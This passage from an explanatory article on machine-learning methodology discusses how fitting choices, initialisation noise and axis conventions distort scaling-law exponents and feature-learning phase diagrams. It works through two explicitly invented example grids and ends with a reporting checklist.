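| 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.20 |

If the noisier network is the lazy one, as it often is, feature learning has only reduced the noise, but the table seems to show that it doubles the exponent. Fitting the ensemble error, or using only training set sizes well below P½, largely avoids this mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that an error in the estimated floor distorts the exponent of a scaling law. It recommends checking whether deviations from the fit follow a pattern, and testing the fit on larger runs that were left out of it.

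Li and colleagues measured how strongly such choices affect a fit. They used language models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and data from two earlier studies, to estimate the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. The fitted law put the best ratio for large models below 18 when they kept only models trained at ratios of up to 18, and above 22 when they kept only those trained at ratios of at least 22. Dropping the largest models or using one learning rate for every size also shifted the result substantially.

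Even with the data fixed, more than one power law may fit well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an artificial dataset for which two power laws both came within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. On four published datasets, laws that fitted at least as well as the one found by a standard method differed by factors of 14 to 146.

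Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the space of possible parameters into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the misfit in each. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and subdivides the rest. The remaining boxes give guaranteed limits on the prediction, within the region searched. They tested the method on scaling laws. With a single input, the scaling law they used is a constant plus A·P^(−β), which also describes a learning curve that levels off, so the method could show how well a phase diagram determines β.

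### Two invented grids

The invented numbers below illustrate several of these corrections together. Grid A gives the squared error of individual networks of width 100 learning a target with a root-mean-square size of 1. The brackets give the share of that error that ensembling removes.

| Grid A | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100 | 0.50 (4%) | 0.50 (12%) | 0.50 (20%) |
| P = 1,000 | 0.05 (20%) | 0.10 (40%) | 0.20 (50%) |

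Grid B comes from networks learning a harder target with a root-mean-square size of 2. It shows the squared error of large ensembles, with the feature-learning strength γ on the horizontal axis.

| Grid B | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1,000 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| P = 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The horizontal axes of grids A and B run in opposite directions, with the left column at the feature-learning end of grid A and the lazy end of grid B. A reader who misses this could conclude that the two tasks behave alike, because at P = 1,000 the error rises from left to right in both grids. With the axes aligned, feature learning seems to have opposite effects, since at P = 1,000 it cuts the error to a quarter on task A and raises it by 20% on task B.

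Multiplying α by √100 in grid A and dividing 1/γ by the target size of 2 in grid B makes the output scales comparable. The columns of both grids then correspond to rescaled output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10, in opposite orders. Removing the share of the error due to noise from grid A makes the errors comparable. Its rows become 0.48, 0.44 and 0.40 at P = 100, and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 at P = 1,000.

Suppose the kernel limit has errors of 0.40 and 0.10 at task A's two training set sizes, and 1.60 and 0.40 at task B's. The target in B has a variance of 4, so the kernel error is 40% of the variance at P₀ = 100 on task A and at P₀ = 1,000 on task B. Dividing each training set size by its task's P₀, and each error by the kernel error in the same row, turns both grids into the same table.

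| Both grids | α√h / target size = 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/P₀ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| P/P₀ = 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

On both tasks, feature learning is slightly harmful when training data are scarce and very helpful with ten times as much data. The tasks seemed to disagree at P = 1,000 because the comparison was between the later stage of task A and the earlier stage of task B. Real grids would agree only to within their noise, and any larger difference that remained after the matching might be a real difference between the tasks.

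### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column separates remedies that researchers have tested from proposals.

| What to report with a diagram | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|
| α√h for every network, the size of the labels and the number of weight matrices | Tested for α√h on fully connected networks |
| Learning rates and the rule for stopping | Tested; a fixed learning rate changes fitted scaling laws |
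| Individual error, ensemble error and ensemble size | Tested; separates initialisation noise from other error |
| Error relative to the kernel limit, on one colour scale | Proposal |
| How classes were grouped and inputs reduced, with results for several groupings | Proposal |
| The kernel's learning curve for each task | Proposal as a unit for P |
| Every trained point, with the number of runs kept and discarded | Proposal |
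| Boundaries at several thresholds | Used for the lazy boundary in the 2020 diagrams |
| The fitting range, the assumed floor and the spread of nearly equal fits for each exponent | Tested on scaling laws, not on phase diagrams |
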